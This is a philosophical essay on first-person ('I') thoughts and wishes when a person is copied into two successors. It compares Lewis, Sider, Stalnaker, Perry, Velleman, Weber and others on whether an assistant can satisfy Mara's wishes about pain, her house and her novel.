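Lewis's reply to Parfit depends on Left and Right sharing a single thought in the morning. Kovacs (2024), in *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered*, argues that there would be two. Suppose surgeons divide Tom's brain while he is thinking that grass is green, and both successors are still thinking it afterwards. Tom's thought can't be identical to both of their thoughts, because they are two separate thoughts. It would be arbitrary to say that it continued as only one of them, and it can't have ended, because nothing interrupted it.

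Lewis could say that two thoughts overlapped and then separated, as he says of persons. Kovacs objects that thoughts don't have stages. A headache can come in throbs, and each throb is a pain. But when we think that grass is green, we don't think "grass" first and "green" a moment later. We have the whole thought for as long as it lasts, an observation Kovacs takes from the philosopher Peter Geach. The remaining option is that Tom had two identical thoughts before the operation. The same argument applies to beliefs and desires.

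Mara would then have two desires at eleven to live alone in the house, one belonging to Left and the other to Right. Both desires could be singular after all, but the same approach causes a problem for beliefs. Kovacs imagines Tamar, whose fork will leave one healthy successor and one with three months to live. She believes she will see her children grow up. If there are really two such beliefs, one is true and the other false, and neither believer can find out which is hers.

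Duplicate desires could also affect how much a wish counts. Kovacs discusses a puzzle about sharing a cake among five people, one of whom will later split into 128. If all 128 already exist before the first split, it seems that they should get the whole cake. We might avoid this by adding up the welfare of stages, since all 128 share one stage before that split. This works if welfare is pleasure. But if welfare is getting what you want, that one stage may have many identical desires for cake, and the puzzle returns. On that view, Mara's desire to be rid of her pain at eleven counts twice, even though the pain counts only once.

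Kovacs doesn't claim to have a solution. The argument needs a mental state that continues through the fork without a break, so it applies less clearly to someone restored from a week-old backup.

### One person with two futures

In Sider's alternative, there is only one person in the room at eleven, and she can refer to herself as "I". He finds it preposterous that there could be two people there, and proposes that a person is a stage, which lasts only a moment. Mara can still truly say "I was a child" on this view, because Sider thinks the sentence is true if some earlier stage, linked to the present one in the right way, is a child. He calls such a stage a temporal counterpart. Likewise, "I will be F" is true if some later counterpart of me is F.

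Mara has later counterparts on both branches. She can truly say "I will be Left" and "I will be Right", but she can't truly say "I will be both", because no single later stage is both women. Sider (2018) puts a similar case in symbols in *Asymmetric personal identity*. F₁ means "in one day it will be the case that", and Rx means "x wakes in a red room". If one successor will wake in a red room and the other in a blue one, then F₁Rx ∧ F₁¬Rx is true of the person before the fork, but F₁(Rx ∧ ¬Rx) is false. Sider accepts that describing such an odd case requires an odd logic. On Lewis's account, by contrast, "I will wake in a red room" would be neither true nor false.

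Suppose a wish comes true whenever the matching "I will" sentence is true. If Left gets the house, then on the weak reading "I will live alone in the house" was true of Mara at eleven, but so was "I will not live alone in the house."

This makes it hard to explain uncertainty before a fork. Imagine someone who has forked many times and remembers waking in a red room about half the time and a blue room the other half. Before her next fork, she would probably think red and blue equally likely. On the counterpart account, it seems she should be certain of red and also certain of blue. Sider agrees that she can reasonably be unsure, so he introduces a special kind of thought about one's own future, which he calls *de se futura*. A person can be uncertain in this way even if she knows which stage she is and everything that will happen. So Sider lets Mara ask before noon which successor she will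 be, a question that Noonan thinks she can't yet ask.

### Identity in one direction

Counterparts also let Sider claim that personal identity can be asymmetric. In his version of James Thurber's story, the suburban daydreamer Walter Mitty gets out of bed every night and actually fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers both his days and his earlier nights, while Daytime Mitty knows nothing about the nights. Sider thinks Nighttime Mitty can truly say "I lived a boring suburban life earlier today", but that Daytime Mitty would be wrong to say "I will fight crime this evening".

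He explains this by separating the relations that make us identify with our past from those that make us identify with our future. Memory gives a later person a reason to think of an earlier one as himself. Anticipating experiences and forming intentions give an earlier person a reason to think of a later one as himself. Mitty has only the first kind of link between his days and nights. The counterpart relation, unlike strict identity, can hold in one direction only.

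Sider credits Liz Harman with the objection that if Mitty died at dawn after his first night out, we would say that he had simply got up and fought crime. Sider answers that the original case is different because it involves a long series of forgotten nights. But then whether Daytime Mitty will be tonight's crime-fighter depends on what happens on other nights, which fits badly with the idea that survival depends only on you and your successor. Lewis's weak reading had a similar problem.

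If identity can be asymmetric, Left and Right might both truly say "I was Mara" even if Mara could not have truly said "I will be Left", so their memories may prove less than they seem to. The philosopher David Velleman argues that someone about to fork can't properly anticipate either successor's experiences, because she would first have to stipulate which successor she was imagining. Sider doubts this, since the veteran in his example seems able to look forward to waking up in one of the rooms.

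### Weak or strong for each of Mara's wishes

Suppose the assistant has one dose of medicine and gives it to Left. It also gives Left the house, and only Right finishes the novel. Neither the weak nor the strong reading works for all three of Mara's wishes. If we read them all weakly, she got everything she wanted, even though Right is in agony. If we read them all strongly, she got nothing, and two of the wishes could never have come true.

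We can instead adapt the test Lewis applied to survival insurance. For each wish, we describe to Mara an arrangement that satisfies only its weak form and ask whether she would be fairly content with it.

Mara would surely not be content with relief from pain for only one successor, since she has as much reason to dread Right's afternoon as to look forward to Left's. This wish needs the strong reading, and Sider's account helps explain why. If the assistant treats only Left, "I will be free of pain" and "I will be in pain" are both true of Mara, and she wanted the second to be false. It is false only if no successor is in pain. Survival is different because she mainly wants "I will be alive" to be true, and one living successor is enough for that. But on the strong reading, her wish about pain is equally unsatisfied whether the assistant treats only Left or nobody, and treating Left is obviously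 better. An assistant with too little medicine for both should therefore also care about how much pain remains.

The weak reading is the right one for the house. Mara might well be content for one successor to keep the place if the alternative were selling it to strangers. If she mostly dreaded having to move out, she would be less content, because one of her successors will have to. The weak reading also covers only what Mara wanted in the morning. By one o'clock Right can say "I" again and has her own wish to live there. Giving the house to Left doesn't satisfy that wish.

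Which reading fits the novel depends on why Mara wanted to be the one to finish it. If she cared about being the sole author of the ending, the weak reading fits, and Left must stop writing so that Right can finish alone. If she only wanted to keep editors and ghostwriters away from it, Left and Right could write the last chapter together, although neither would be the one who finished it. The wish would then be "let us finish it together", a third kind of plural wish that is neither weak nor strong. Parfit considered a similar idea as an account of survival, and rejected it. On that account, the two successors together make up the original person, as three crowns make up the Pope's crown.

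## Replacing "I" with a description or a name

All the readings so far keep an "I" or a "we" in Mara's wishes and specify what it covers. A more radical approach is to replace the pronoun. On one version, "I" is short for a description, such as "the person with these memories" or "the thinker of this thought". On the other, it is short for a name or tag that belongs to a particular individual, such as "Mara" or an account number.

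Replacing "I" with a name or description would suit anyone who has to act on other people's wishes. "I live alone in my house" is about a different person each time a new speaker says it, but "Mara lives alone at 12 Mill Lane" is about Mara whoever says it. An assistant can write the second sentence down and pass it to another assistant, and an auditor who never met Mara can check ten years later whether it is true. Reading it won't make anyone want the house for himself. Wills already identify beneficiaries by name or description.

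### One person required, two found

Perry considers a defender of descriptions who treats "I" as a convenient shortcut. When someone says "I", she has in mind some concept that fits only her, and her hearers don't need to know which concept it is. Let D be that description and F be what she wants to be true of herself. Her wish is then:

∃x (D(x) ∧ ∀y (D(y) → y = x) ∧ F(x))

In words, someone fits D, nobody else fits D, and that person is F. This is Bertrand Russell's analysis of "the". The requirement that nobody else fits D is the uniqueness condition.

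Let D be the description "continues Mara's mind". At eleven only one woman fits D. At one o'clock Left and Right both do, so the uniqueness condition is false, which makes the whole formula false. Mara's wish for the house therefore fails even if Left lives there alone, and her wish to be free of pain fails even if neither woman is in pain.

The result is even stranger if we phrase the second wish as "it is not the case that the person who continues Mara's mind is in pain". This sentence becomes true once two people fit the description, even if both are in agony. An assistant that stored the wish in this form could fulfil it by copying her.

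"The thinker of this thought" avoids some of this trouble, because at one o'clock Left and Right are thinking separate thoughts, each with one thinker. But "this" depends on context just as "I" does, so the description doesn't remove the dependence on context. It also doesn't help with the wish Mara had at eleven, because to know whether the thinker of that thought now has the house, we would have to know who she has become.

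As Perry warned, a description may also fail to fit the person who has it in mind. If one of Mara's childhood memories is really a story her sister told her, nobody is "the person who did all the things I remember doing", but treatment would still give Mara what she wants.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the uniqueness condition and say either that *at least one* person who fits D is F, or that *everyone* who fits D is F. On Mara's wishes, these give much the same results as Lewis's weak and strong plurals. But Lewis's "us" covers only people who share the thought, whereas a description such as "has Mara's memories" covers anyone who fits it, even someone in another galaxy whose memories match hers by chance. The "everyone" version must also require that somebody fits the description. Otherwise, if the procedure kills Mara and leaves no successor, it is trivially true that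 everyone who continues her mind lives alone in the house, because there is no such person.

Another repair uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that a later person is me only if she continues me more closely than anyone else does. "I" would then mean "the person who continues Mara most closely". Suppose Right had lost a year of memories in the copying. Left would be the closest continuer, and giving her the house would satisfy Mara's wish. But Right's pain would not affect whether Mara's wish to be free of pain was satisfied, even though Right remembers nearly all of Mara's life. Whether "I" referred to Right would also depend on whether Left survived, since Right would have been the closest continuer if Left had died on the operating table.

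In the actual case, Left and Right are tied, so on Nozick's view neither of them is Mara. This is the same result we got from the uniqueness condition. We could break the tie in favor of whoever woke up first, but this would give one woman everything because of a difference that nobody cares about. Near-ties are almost as bad, because if Right had forgotten one phone number, Left would be the closest continuer and Right would get nothing.

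The last repair is to add detail until the description fits only one woman, as "the person with these memories who wakes in the left-hand room" does. But Mara had no such description in mind when she said she wanted the house. Left also couldn't use it to decide whether to start packing, because she doesn't know which of the matching rooms she is in.

Suppose the assistant treats both women's pain, gives Left the house and lets Right finish the novel alone. Whether Mara got what she wanted depends on the description:

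| What replaces "I" | Free of pain? | Lives alone in the house? | Finishes the novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only person who continues Mara's mind | No | No | No |
| At least one person who does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who does (and someone does) | Yes | No | No |
| The closest continuer, given a tie | No | No | No |
| The one who wakes in the left-hand room | Yes | Yes | No |

### Stalnaker's particular individuals

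Robert Stalnaker's view is closer to the name version. As Schwarz explains in *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Stalnaker holds that the contents of assertions and belief reports never involve a center. When the amnesiac Lingens says "I am sad", the content is the set of ordinary worlds in which Lingens is sad. His hearer can believe the same thing, and Lingens can still believe it tomorrow, when he would put it as "I was sad yesterday".

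Lewis's contents are purely qualitative, concerning only what things are like, while Stalnaker's involve actual individuals. For Stalnaker, two worlds can match in every qualitative respect and still differ over which individual is which. Schwarz's earlier post, *Stalnaker on self-location*, applies this to Lewis's two gods. Lewis puts both gods in a single world and has each wonder which center is his. On Stalnaker's account, each god is unsure which of two worlds is actual, one where he is on the tallest mountain or one where he is on the coldest.

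But suppose Lingens believes he is someone else, called Gustav Lauben. We can't describe him as thinking that Lingens is Lauben, since he may know that they are different people. Stalnaker instead takes the content to be about the words themselves, so that Lingens believes that whoever is producing this particular utterance is sad. Thoughts can play the same role as utterances. Left, alone in her room, can wonder whether this very thought is occurring in the left-hand room or the right-hand one. Right has an exactly similar but separate thought, so she is wondering about something else.

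On Lewis's view, Left and Right both want the same property, living alone in the house. On Stalnaker's, they want different things as soon as there are two of them, because Left's wish is about Left and Right's is about Right. An assistant might well prefer to record the wishes Stalnaker's way, because it can then tell from their contents alone that they conflict.

However, the account implies that someone who knew everything about a world, including which individual is which, could not still wonder where she was in it, and Schwarz finds this implausible. He also thinks the account makes action hard to explain. Suppose two people want to meet and must turn in opposite directions to do so. They have the same uncentered beliefs and desires, yet they rightly do different things. Stalnaker does use centers to link a believer to the worlds compatible with her beliefs, but Schwarz complains that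 Stalnaker never explains how these links would solve the problem, which Lewis's centered contents solve without any addition.

In *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, Milano (2018) also sides with Lewis. She distinguishes between reasoning like a cartographer, who uses what they know about themselves to work out what the world is like, and reasoning like a pathfinder, who uses a map to find out where they are. She argues that only Lewis's account allows for both.

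Stalnaker's account also doesn't explain what Mara is asking at eleven when she wonders which woman she will be. On his account, she would have to be asking which world is actual, so there would have to be one world in which she becomes Left and another in which she becomes Right. Philosophers of personal identity disagree about whether there are two such worlds.

### Whom "Mara" denotes after noon

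A name has an advantage over a description because it normally stays with its bearer however much she changes. Parents call a baby Mara, other people pick up the name from them, and forty years later it still denotes her, though hardly any early description of her still fits. But this also means that whom "Mara" denotes at one o'clock depends on what happened to its bearer at noon.

If Mara stopped existing because neither successor had the better claim to be her, the name refers to someone who is gone, as "Socrates" does. If Lewis is right that two people shared her body all along, the name has been ambiguous since she was a baby, because her parents never gave it to one of them rather than the other. If Sider is right, "Mara" at eleven refers to a stage with counterparts on both branches, so the name doesn't single out either woman. If there is some further fact about which woman she became,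 the name refers to that woman, but the assistant can't find out which of the two she is.

So in Mara's case, no account of the old name identifies one person for the assistant to give the keys to. If her original body had survived beside a copy, people would probably go on calling the woman in that body "Mara", but that naming convention wouldn't show that Mara had wanted the house for whoever kept her body.

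New names avoid the problem, because after noon "Left" and "Right" each denote one woman. Mara could also introduce a name in advance, by stipulating at eleven that "Lefty" denotes whoever wakes in the left-hand room. "Lefty lives alone in the house" would then be public, checkable and definite before the fork. But by choosing that outcome, Mara would be making a new decision in Lefty's favour rather than restating what she wanted, and she has no reason to favour Lefty.

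### Was "I" ever special?

Some philosophers think we lose nothing by removing "I". Magidor calls the opposite view a myth and denies that attitudes about oneself require us to replace ordinary possible worlds with centered ones. In a passage quoted in Paul's *First personal modes of presentation and the structure of empathy*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever retell Perry's story of the messy shopper without the first person. Someone goes around the supermarket looking for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When he learns that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. The change in his behaviour has the same structure as the change in Perry's.

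The sceptics also argue that we can explain actions without "I". In *Understanding 'I'*, a review of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, Cappelen and Dever (2017) give the example of François, who ducks because he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. Bermúdez objects that François could believe and want all this without ducking, if he thought he was someone else. Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations assume normal conditions. For example, Alex's thirst explains why she picks up a glass of water, even though she wouldn't have picked it up if she were tied to a chair.

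This reply is reasonable for ordinary life, where people are rarely confused about who they are, but it is much weaker for forks. Anyone who wakes up in one of two matching rooms is unsure which of two people she is, so the confusion that Cappelen and Dever set aside as abnormal would be common among forks.

Another objection is that two people can share all these attitudes and act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes a bystander, Anais, who also wants François to be safe but runs for help instead of ducking. Cappelen and Dever answer that "François ducks" is an action available to François and not to her. Magidor similarly points out that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill by lifting Jill's. Stephan Torre replies that having the action available isn't enough, because if Anais had a magical power to make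 François duck but didn't know it, she wouldn't use it.

*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) gives more examples. In one, Jeeve Stobs, a chief executive too distracted to keep track of where he is, can get a beer without needing any thought about himself. When he wants one, his assistants find it and bring it to him. If he is too distracted even to ask, they monitor his brain and act on what they find there.

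Now suppose Stobs forks. The assistants look into two brains and find the same wish in each, that Stobs have a beer. They can bring two beers. But if the wish is that Stobs live alone in Palo Alto, they don't know what to do. They had no trouble before the fork, because there was only one Stobs to serve. The wish seemed complete without an "I" only because the assistants already knew whom they were serving.

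Something similar happens with their robot, Robbie, who navigates by a map on which he is just another object, labeled "R". If we copied Robbie, each robot would have to connect "R" to the machine that its own motors move. Cappelen and Dever could say that the wiring makes this connection, since each robot's satellite receiver updates the position of "R", and neither robot needs any special thought about itself. That seems right, but an assistant is not wired to Left or Right in this way, so someone has to tell it which woman a label belongs to.

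The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that "I" expresses a name in the language of thought, and that the thinker knows how to move the name's bearer directly. According to the encyclopedia, she denies that this name is an indexical, because its reference doesn't depend on the context in which someone uses it. Copying a person makes this denial harder to believe, because it would put the same name into two heads that control different bodies. If the name refers in each case to the person whose body that head controls, its reference depends on whose head it is in.

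### Thoughts about now

In *Islands of Perspectival Thought*, Morgan (2023) agrees with the sceptics about "I" but not about "now". He uses Magidor's example of Ofra, who intends that Oxfam receive a donation and reaches into her pocket for a banknote. According to Morgan, Ofra donates, rather than somebody else, because the intention is hers and one person's mental states can't pass to another. She doesn't need the thought "I am the one to do it".

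The time of an action is different, because people often form an intention and act on it later. The time at which someone has an intention therefore doesn't explain why she acts when she does. If Morgan intends to do his physiotherapy exercises at 12.03, that won't get him started unless he realises that it is 12.03 *now*. An agent has to choose when to act because she exists at many times, but she is only one agent, so she never has to choose which agent to act through.

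Forking weakens that last claim. Suppose that at eleven Mara intends that the novel be finished and doesn't mind who finishes it. By one o'clock Left and Right both have this intention, so the fact that it was Mara's doesn't explain why Left is the one writing. Morgan could reply that Left is acting on her own intention and Right on hers. But then both women will write the same ending. To divide the work, each needs to know which part is hers, and the obvious way to settle that is for one of them to say, "I'll write it, you check it."

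Even if Morgan is right about action, his argument doesn't remove "I" from most of Mara's wishes. Ofra's intention is about Oxfam and leaves Ofra out, and Morgan says this is why the example works. If she had intended that *Ofra* donate, we could ask why that would move her unless she knew she was Ofra. Mara's wish for a clean river is like the intention about Oxfam. Her wish for the house is about who lives there, so we can't leave her out of it.

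Perry keeps both the public content and the "I" by distinguishing what someone believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state he would express with "I am making a mess". Helpful shoppers in that state all check their own carts, though each has a belief about a different person. If we extend this to desire, Left and Right are in the same state but want different things. An assistant can use Left's name to record what she wants, but it must refer to her state to explain why she starts packing.

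Paul concedes to Cappelen and Dever that "I" isn't special as a piece of language. She still thinks there is a distinctive way of grasping a fact about oneself, and compares it to seeing red for the first time after learning all the science of colour. She adds that a feeling of "that's me" is not enough, because the thought also has to pick out the right individual. In an ordinary life, a thought that comes with the feeling does both. But Left and Right have the same feeling about different individuals, so the assistant can't work out which of them to serve from how Mara grasped her wish.

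### How descriptions do on the five tests

Replacing "I" with a description gives Mara's preference a definite satisfaction condition, before and after the fork, once we choose the description and decide whether one, some or all of the people who fit it must get what she wanted. But Mara may never have made these choices, so the assistant could precisely record something she didn't want.

Descriptions work badly when the copying goes unnoticed. If a description must fit exactly one person, a hidden copy on somebody's private computer would defeat every wish Mara has for herself, although nothing in her life had changed. If it only has to fit at least one person, the hidden copy's comfort could satisfy Mara's wish to be comfortable while she herself was in agony.

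Whether Mara would endorse the outcome depends on the repair. She might accept "at least one" for the house and "everyone" for pain relief, but she probably wouldn't accept a rule that gave everything to the one woman who remembered an extra phone number.

The main advantage of replacing "I" with a description is that an assistant can then hold the preference without it becoming about the assistant, as long as the description contains no "this" or "my".

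How copying affects the weight of a claim depends on the wording. With the uniqueness condition, a rival could eliminate Mara's claim to the house by copying her. With "at least one", her claim counts once however many copies there are. With "everyone", each extra copy makes her wish harder to satisfy.

### How names do on the five tests

After the fork, wishes about Left and Right have definite satisfaction conditions. So does a wish about Mara if it concerns the time before noon. If it concerns a later time, its satisfaction conditions are only as definite as the answer to what became of her.

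If nobody notices the fork, the two women won't get new names, so the assistant will file both their requests under "Mara" and may mistake a request from the second for a change of mind by the first. Giving each body or running process its own serial number would prevent this mix-up. But Mara wanted the house for herself, and a serial number doesn't settle which of the two women that is.

The assistant can't tell from the names what Mara would endorse. She might be happy with an assignment she had made herself, such as giving the house to "Lefty", but the assistant would need to ask her before noon.

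On the fourth test, names do as well as descriptions, because an assistant can want Left to have the house without wanting the house for itself. The assistant still has to recognise Left, which may be difficult when Right looks exactly like her and both say they are Mara.

A single entry under "Mara" doesn't gain weight when two women share the name. But once Left and Right want different things, each needs her own entry, and Left could add entries supporting her preferences by copying herself. The assistant would then need a separate rule for how much each entry counts.

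## Fixing "I" by its causes

A red dot on a street map can pick out a place without naming or describing it because someone put the map there. Ismael and Pollock, in *So You Think You Exist?*, think "I" works in much the same way, and that a thinker refers to herself with it simply by being the one who thinks it. If so, we need to know how a particular thought connects to the world. We don't need a description that fits only Mara, or to know who bears her name after noon.

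Torre and Weber point out that the main rival accounts of de se thought all treat some relation of reference as basic, such as a thinker's relation to herself. Causal and functional accounts try to explain what that relation is. "I" might refer to whoever produced the thought, to whoever receives the perceptions that feed it and moves the body it controls, or to whoever will later carry its effects. When Mara thinks "I'm hungry, I'll make lunch", all three are normally Mara. If she is copied right after having the thought, one woman had it but two will carry its effects.

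### The thinker of the thought

Recanati (2012) proposes that we keep what we learn about each thing in a mental file. What the file is about depends on our relation to the thing, not on whether the contents are true of it. If you see a man across a bar and get everything about him wrong, your file is still about that man. In *First person thought*, Recanati (2014) says each of us has a SELF file, for which the relation is identity, so the file always refers to the thinker.

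This account handles false memories, which are just errors in a file about Mara. It also requires less reflection than descriptions do. Recanati objects to descriptions like "what I am now seeing" because people can think about what they see without reflecting on their own perception. The same objection seems to apply to "the thinker of this thought", since a hungry child can want food for herself without thinking about thoughts.

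After the fork, Left's file refers to Left and Right's file refers to Right, even while neither knows which room she is in. What the files contained before the fork is more of a problem. Perry (1998), in *The Self*, explains why we can normally accumulate knowledge under "I" but not under "here". On Tuesday, in Tokyo, he thinks "Japanese is the official language here". On Friday, in Palo Alto, he thinks "Senator Stanford used to live near here". Both thoughts are true, but it doesn't follow that Stanford lived near a place where Japanese is the official language. Perry says "I" is safer because he will only ever be identical with one person.

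Left wakes up with a file that Mara filled. If Left is not Mara, then combining "I woke up in the left-hand room" with "I bought the house" is the same mistake as combining the thoughts from Tokyo and Palo Alto, because nobody did both. Left can't detect the mistake by introspection, and her claim to the house may depend on it.

### Perceiving and acting

*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry 2023) describes a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who wakes in a military hospital with amnesia and can't find himself on a list of the soldiers who fought in the battle. But when a nurse brings food, he knows who is hungry and whose mouth to put the food in. Perry credits him with a self-notion, which is like a file folder for what he learns in "normally self-informative" ways, such as feeling hunger. It guides "normally self-effecting" actions, such as lifting a fork to his mouth. Perry adds "normally" because a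 mad scientist might cross the nerves from two people's stomachs, so that the more one ate, the fuller the other felt.

The philosopher Gareth Evans held a similar view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* explains, someone with a headache doesn't have to work out whose head hurts before thinking "I have a headache". Her "I"-thoughts respond directly to introspection and other sources of information, and lead directly to action. She can still think about herself when some of these sources temporarily provide no information, as in a sensory deprivation tank. But if her introspection gave her information about one person and her bodily sensations came from another, Evans thought "I" would refer to nobody, although it would seem to her that she was thinking about herself.

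A clean fork doesn't cause this problem, because Left and Right each get a full set of channels, but a faulty fork might. If Left's brain received sensations from Right's body for an hour, Left's complaint "my leg hurts" would have no clear subject, and treating Left's leg would not help.

Ismael and Pollock reach a related view by asking what engineers would have to build into a robot. A robot with goals for itself could identify itself as "the first type 17 robot constructed", but only if its designers could guarantee that the description would fit the robot in any environment it might encounter. Otherwise it needs a symbol with no descriptive content to link what it perceives with what it wants and is trying to do. What the symbol refers to, if anything, depends on the symbol's role in the robot's reasoning and on how the robot's body is situated.

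Ismael and Pollock then imagine a robot spread around a room. It sees through cameras in the corners, thinks with electronics on the ceiling and acts through mechanical hands on electric carts. It learns by experimenting which hands it can move and how to recharge them. Technicians replace the hands every night, and in the morning the robot remembers its plans and carries on. So it can't be identical with its hands, and Ismael and Pollock doubt that it has a location. They add that the robot would work just as well if its "I" referred to nothing, and that the same may be true of us. They call the view that there are no selves "nolipsism". They find the case for it strong but think nobody could rationally believe it.

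Part of their case looks weak. They argue that a person can't stop believing she is at the focal point of her visual field without losing all knowledge of her surroundings. But they also say that perception only needs to locate things relative to "here". If so, she could keep that knowledge and change her mind about where *she* is. In any case, the symbol would still be useful after a fork even if it referred to nothing. An assistant could tell Left's wish for the house from Right's by seeing whose hands start packing because of it.

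### A pointer that moves with the machine

A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a person's goals to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into a file to look for something. The number still leads to the same data if we move the whole computer to another desk, but it leads to different data if we move only the number to a computer with different files. The commenter suggests that a person's goals can point to her in the same way, because the individual who has the goals is in the same place as the individual they are about.

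Suppose we duplicate the whole computer. Each machine's copy of the number leads to data on that machine. The data match at first and then diverge as people use the two machines, much as Left and Right do after noon. Before the duplication, nothing about the number tied it to one later machine rather than the other. Similarly, if we could move just Left's wish for the house into a stranger's head, it would become a wish that the stranger live there.

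In *Self to Self*, Velleman (1996) imagines inheriting Napoleon's memory of seeing the battle of Austerlitz. The "me" in that memory would still be Napoleon, because the image came from Napoleon's experience. So whom we think of as "me" can depend on where a thought came from as well as where it is now. Velleman argues that it can also depend on where the thought is going.

### Velleman on anticipation

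Velleman can imagine being Napoleon by picturing the battlefield as Napoleon saw it. The viewer in that picture is Napoleon only because Velleman has decided so. With a memory, the cause determines who the viewer is. Suppose Velleman remembers a desolate field and believes he inherited the memory from Napoleon, when it really comes from a re-enactment he attended on Breed's Hill in 1976. The field is then Breed's Hill and the viewer is Velleman, whatever he believes. Velleman holds that genuinely first-person thoughts refer to their subject in this way, without the thinker first having to specify who it is.

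Velleman starts with intentions to answer the worry that anticipation is closer to imagination, because we choose what to picture. When Mara intends to write a page tomorrow, she thinks of the writing from the point of view of the person who will do it. She also stores the intention in memory so that it will be there when she needs it. The point of view she has in mind is the one in which the intention will turn up. She doesn't have to say whose it is, because what happens to the intention will determine that.

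The same thing can happen when we picture the future without planning to act. Suppose Mara expects an injection tomorrow. She can picture it as felt by someone who will remember this picture, which Velleman compares to a window she could climb through into the experience. Even if she forgets the picture, it may leave behind a mood or a readiness that affects the experience. She can't reasonably expect the injection to shock someone her anticipation has prepared for it. Picturing the pain this way already involves bracing for it, and Velleman thinks this may be part of why the pain matters to her.

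He therefore separates having a future self from being the same person as someone in the future. Mara's future selves are the people she can think of as "me" in this direct way, and he thinks that when we want to survive, we most want there to be such people.

If Mara is about to fork symmetrically, the causal process that should determine whose experience she is anticipating doesn't single out one person. At eleven she tries to picture two o'clock as it will seem to the person who carries the traces of this picture. But two people will carry them, and she can't form one picture from both points of view. If she decides that she means Left, she is only imagining being Left, as Velleman imagined being Napoleon.

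Looking back is different, because at two o'clock Left and Right can each remember Mara's morning, and their memories lead back to one woman. Velleman finds this asymmetry intuitive. When he imagines splitting tomorrow, he doesn't seem to have much of a future, but when he imagines being the product of a split yesterday, he still seems to have a complete past.

Velleman thinks Mara would lose something important, even though her thoughts would affect both successors and she could care about both. She could no longer simply plan to write a page, because she would have to plan for a particular woman to write it. Borrowing a phrase from Bernard Williams, he calls the thought of which successor she means "one thought too many".

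Sider's case of Walter Mitty raises a different problem. Nighttime Mitty remembers his days, so the afternoon's thoughts still affect him when he fights crime. On Velleman's account, Daytime Mitty could apparently anticipate the fight. But Sider thinks that once Daytime Mitty was used to the arrangement, he wouldn't fear even the torture of Nighttime Mitty, because he would wake up the next day relieved and remember nothing. If Sider is right, carrying the effects of someone's thoughts is not enough to make you that person's future self.

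### Lefty's flu shot

Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, argues that we can anticipate a successor's experiences after all. Suppose you learn that a machine will split you tonight into two people, Lefty and Righty. (This Lefty is unrelated to the name Mara could introduce in advance.) Lefty will wake up in a red room and get a flu shot, while Righty will wake up in a blue room and won't get one. You picture waking up in a red room and feeling the needle. Weber thinks it is natural to say you are anticipating Lefty's experience. You would feel dread if you learned that someone was going to torture Lefty. Even if you were purely selfish, you would accept some pain now to spare Lefty much greater pain tomorrow.

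The causes can't make the picture about Lefty rather than Righty, since they lead equally to both. Velleman thinks the only alternative is a decision, which would turn anticipation into imagination. Weber replies that the details of the picture, together with your other beliefs, can make it about Lefty. For example, you picture someone in a red room getting a flu shot, and you believe that Lefty will be the only successor in that position. In a more vivid version, the machine tattoos each successor's name on an arm, and you picture waking up to find "Lefty" on yours.

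Weber also denies that an anticipated experience must bear traces of the anticipation. He might look forward to playing a Bach fugue while so absorbed that the experience would be the same if he had never thought about it beforehand. In a more extreme case, a brain zap will erase your memories, beliefs and character without interrupting your consciousness, and the person who remains will then get a flu shot. Weber thinks you can still anticipate getting the shot.

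Instead of traces, Weber requires you to assume that the experience will continue your stream of consciousness. Each moment in a stream runs into the next, as when we listen to a long note on a flute. Sleep interrupts the stream, so he adds that two days' streams are continuous if the brain that produced them could have filled the gap between them. He bases our special concern for our own futures on the same continuity. A stream can continue into two people, so you can anticipate Lefty's morning and then, separately, Righty's. Weber doesn't think you can anticipate both at once, because you can't imagine a divided consciousness from the inside. He reports that the philosopher Ehring allows anticipating both at once if the two successors' experiences are exactly alike, which would cover Mara's successors when they first wake in their matching rooms. *Fission and anticipating having an experience*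 argues that even Velleman's account permits anticipation in some variants of fission.

Weber's reply does bring description back, since the description "the one who gets a flu shot in the red room" selects Lefty. But description has a smaller role than it had as a replacement for "I", when a second person who fitted the description could defeat a wish. Here it only selects among people who you assume will continue your consciousness. A stranger getting a flu shot in another red room is not a candidate, and Righty's existence doesn't defeat the wish.

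But details can only pick out one person if they differ between the candidates. When Mara pictures waking up in one of the matching rooms, nothing in the picture fits Left better than Right, or Right better than Left. Weber accepts that a picture can leave open who its subject is, just as it can leave open which chair you will be sitting on.

A worse problem arises if Mara knows that one successor will get the house but the assistant hasn't decided which. If she pictures reading in her kitchen, the picture is about whoever gets the house, and if she pictures packing and moving out, it is about the other successor. She can look forward to the first and dread the second, but neither picture helps the assistant choose, because whichever successor it chose would be the one in the kitchen.

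### Before the fork, just after it and years later

The table shows whom "I" refers to on each account, using Velleman's version for the last row.

| What fixes "I" | Mara's thought at eleven | Left's and Right's thoughts at one | Their thoughts twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the thought | Mara | Left in Left's, Right in Right's | Left in Left's, Right in Right's |
| Whose senses feed it and whose body it moves | Mara | Left in Left's, Right in Right's | Left in Left's, Right in Right's |
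| Who will carry its effects | Nobody, for times when both successors carry them | Left's later self in Left's, Right's later self in Right's | The same, unless one of them is about to fork |

The first two rows identify who had the wish at eleven. But neither they nor the description "the thinker of this thought" determines whether Mara would count as living in the house if Left lived there. No fact about Mara's nerves that morning settles this either.

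On Velleman's account, who Mara's hope is about can also depend on the date it concerns. The problem arises for any future moment when Mara has two successors. If Right dies after ten years, only Left carries the effects of Mara's thoughts from then on, so her hope of growing old in the house might be about Left, even though her hope of sleeping there tonight is about nobody.

Forgetting could have the same effect. If Right loses all trace of Mara's intention to finish the novel, only Left remains to carry it out. It seems wrong for Right's health or memory to determine whether Mara's plans were about Left. That would also give the assistant a perverse way to settle a dispute, by making one of the women forget what Mara had intended.

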